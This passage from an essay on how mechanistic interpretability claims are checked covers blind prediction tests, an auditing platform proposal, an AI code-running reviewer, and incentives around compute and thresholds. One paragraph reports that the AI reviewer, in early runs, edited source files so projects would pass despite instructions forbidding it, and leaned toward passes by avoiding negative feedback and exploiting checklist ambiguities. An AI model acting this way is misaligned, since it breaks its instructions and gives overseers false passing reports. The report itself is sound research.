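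Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network, with a claim about dimensions of the network's internal state that do not vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, the blind prediction achieved an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Perhaps more tellingly, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed the thresholds registered in advance, so the procedure can reject claims as well as confirm them.

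Bugaud designed the procedure for claims about a population of models, so it is harder to apply to most circuit claims. The IOI claim, for example, is about one model, GPT-2 small, and testing it on fresh models would require retraining GPT-2 small from other seeds. Researchers could still borrow much of the procedure by registering the circuit, the ablation, the metric and a margin, and then generating new prompts as the test data.

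*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after publication. It describes a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found that both were partly right but not comparable because their methods differed. The paper calls for a public platform where researchers can post critiques, replications and negative results at any time. Experts would turn the practices that work well there into guidelines, and a tracking system would record which arguments each claim depends on. If a later study undermined an ablation method, readers could find the circuit claims that rely on it. The paper gives early examples, but it proposes this system rather than reporting on one already in use.

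Bai and colleagues want reviewers to run the code. In their trial, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had found, plus 51 they had missed. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of checklist items. Agreement fell to about 45% when it could read the papers or the code but not run anything. The human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project, so a second reviewer might have caught some of the 51 additional failures.

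In early runs, the AI reviewer sometimes changed source files so that a project would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files. They also noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback and would use ambiguities in the checklist to award a pass.

### Compute, thresholds and incentives

Some checks may be rare because they take a lot of compute. The bootstrap of Méloux and colleagues requires 100 searches for each circuit, and the certificate of Anani and colleagues requires 1,000. In a model with billions of parameters, that may take more compute than an academic group has. But a confidence interval for a fixed circuit takes almost no extra compute, because researchers have already computed the score on every prompt to get the average. A second ablation requires another evaluation of the circuit but no new search. The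 shared task's results include neither, so compute is unlikely to be the main reason that checks are rare.

Researchers also have few agreed thresholds. The 0.8 threshold for stability is tentative, and a sensible equivalence margin depends on the claim. A reviewer can therefore ask for a stability check but has no settled basis for rejecting a circuit that scores 0.6. Disclosure norms avoid this difficulty because authors are expected only to report a result, not to reach a required value, but readers must then judge whether the result is good enough. Checklists with yes-or-no items have the opposite problem. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that users of their checklist must give a verdict even where the evidence is mixed.

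Incentives probably matter more. A leaderboard that ranks methods by CPR rewards a higher CPR, not a narrower interval around it. An author with a faithfulness score of 87% gains little by trying another ablation, since a similar score would be only somewhat reassuring and a much lower one may prevent publication. Reviewers rarely have time to find out what an author left untested. In the trial by Bai and colleagues, human reviewers needed an average of 3.35 hours for each project by human researchers, while MechEvalAgent took about an hour.

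Conferences could change these incentives, but asking authors about statistical significance may not be enough. Bai and colleagues point out that leading machine learning conferences already do this. Four of the ten human projects in their sample still failed that item, although not all of them had necessarily gone through such a conference.
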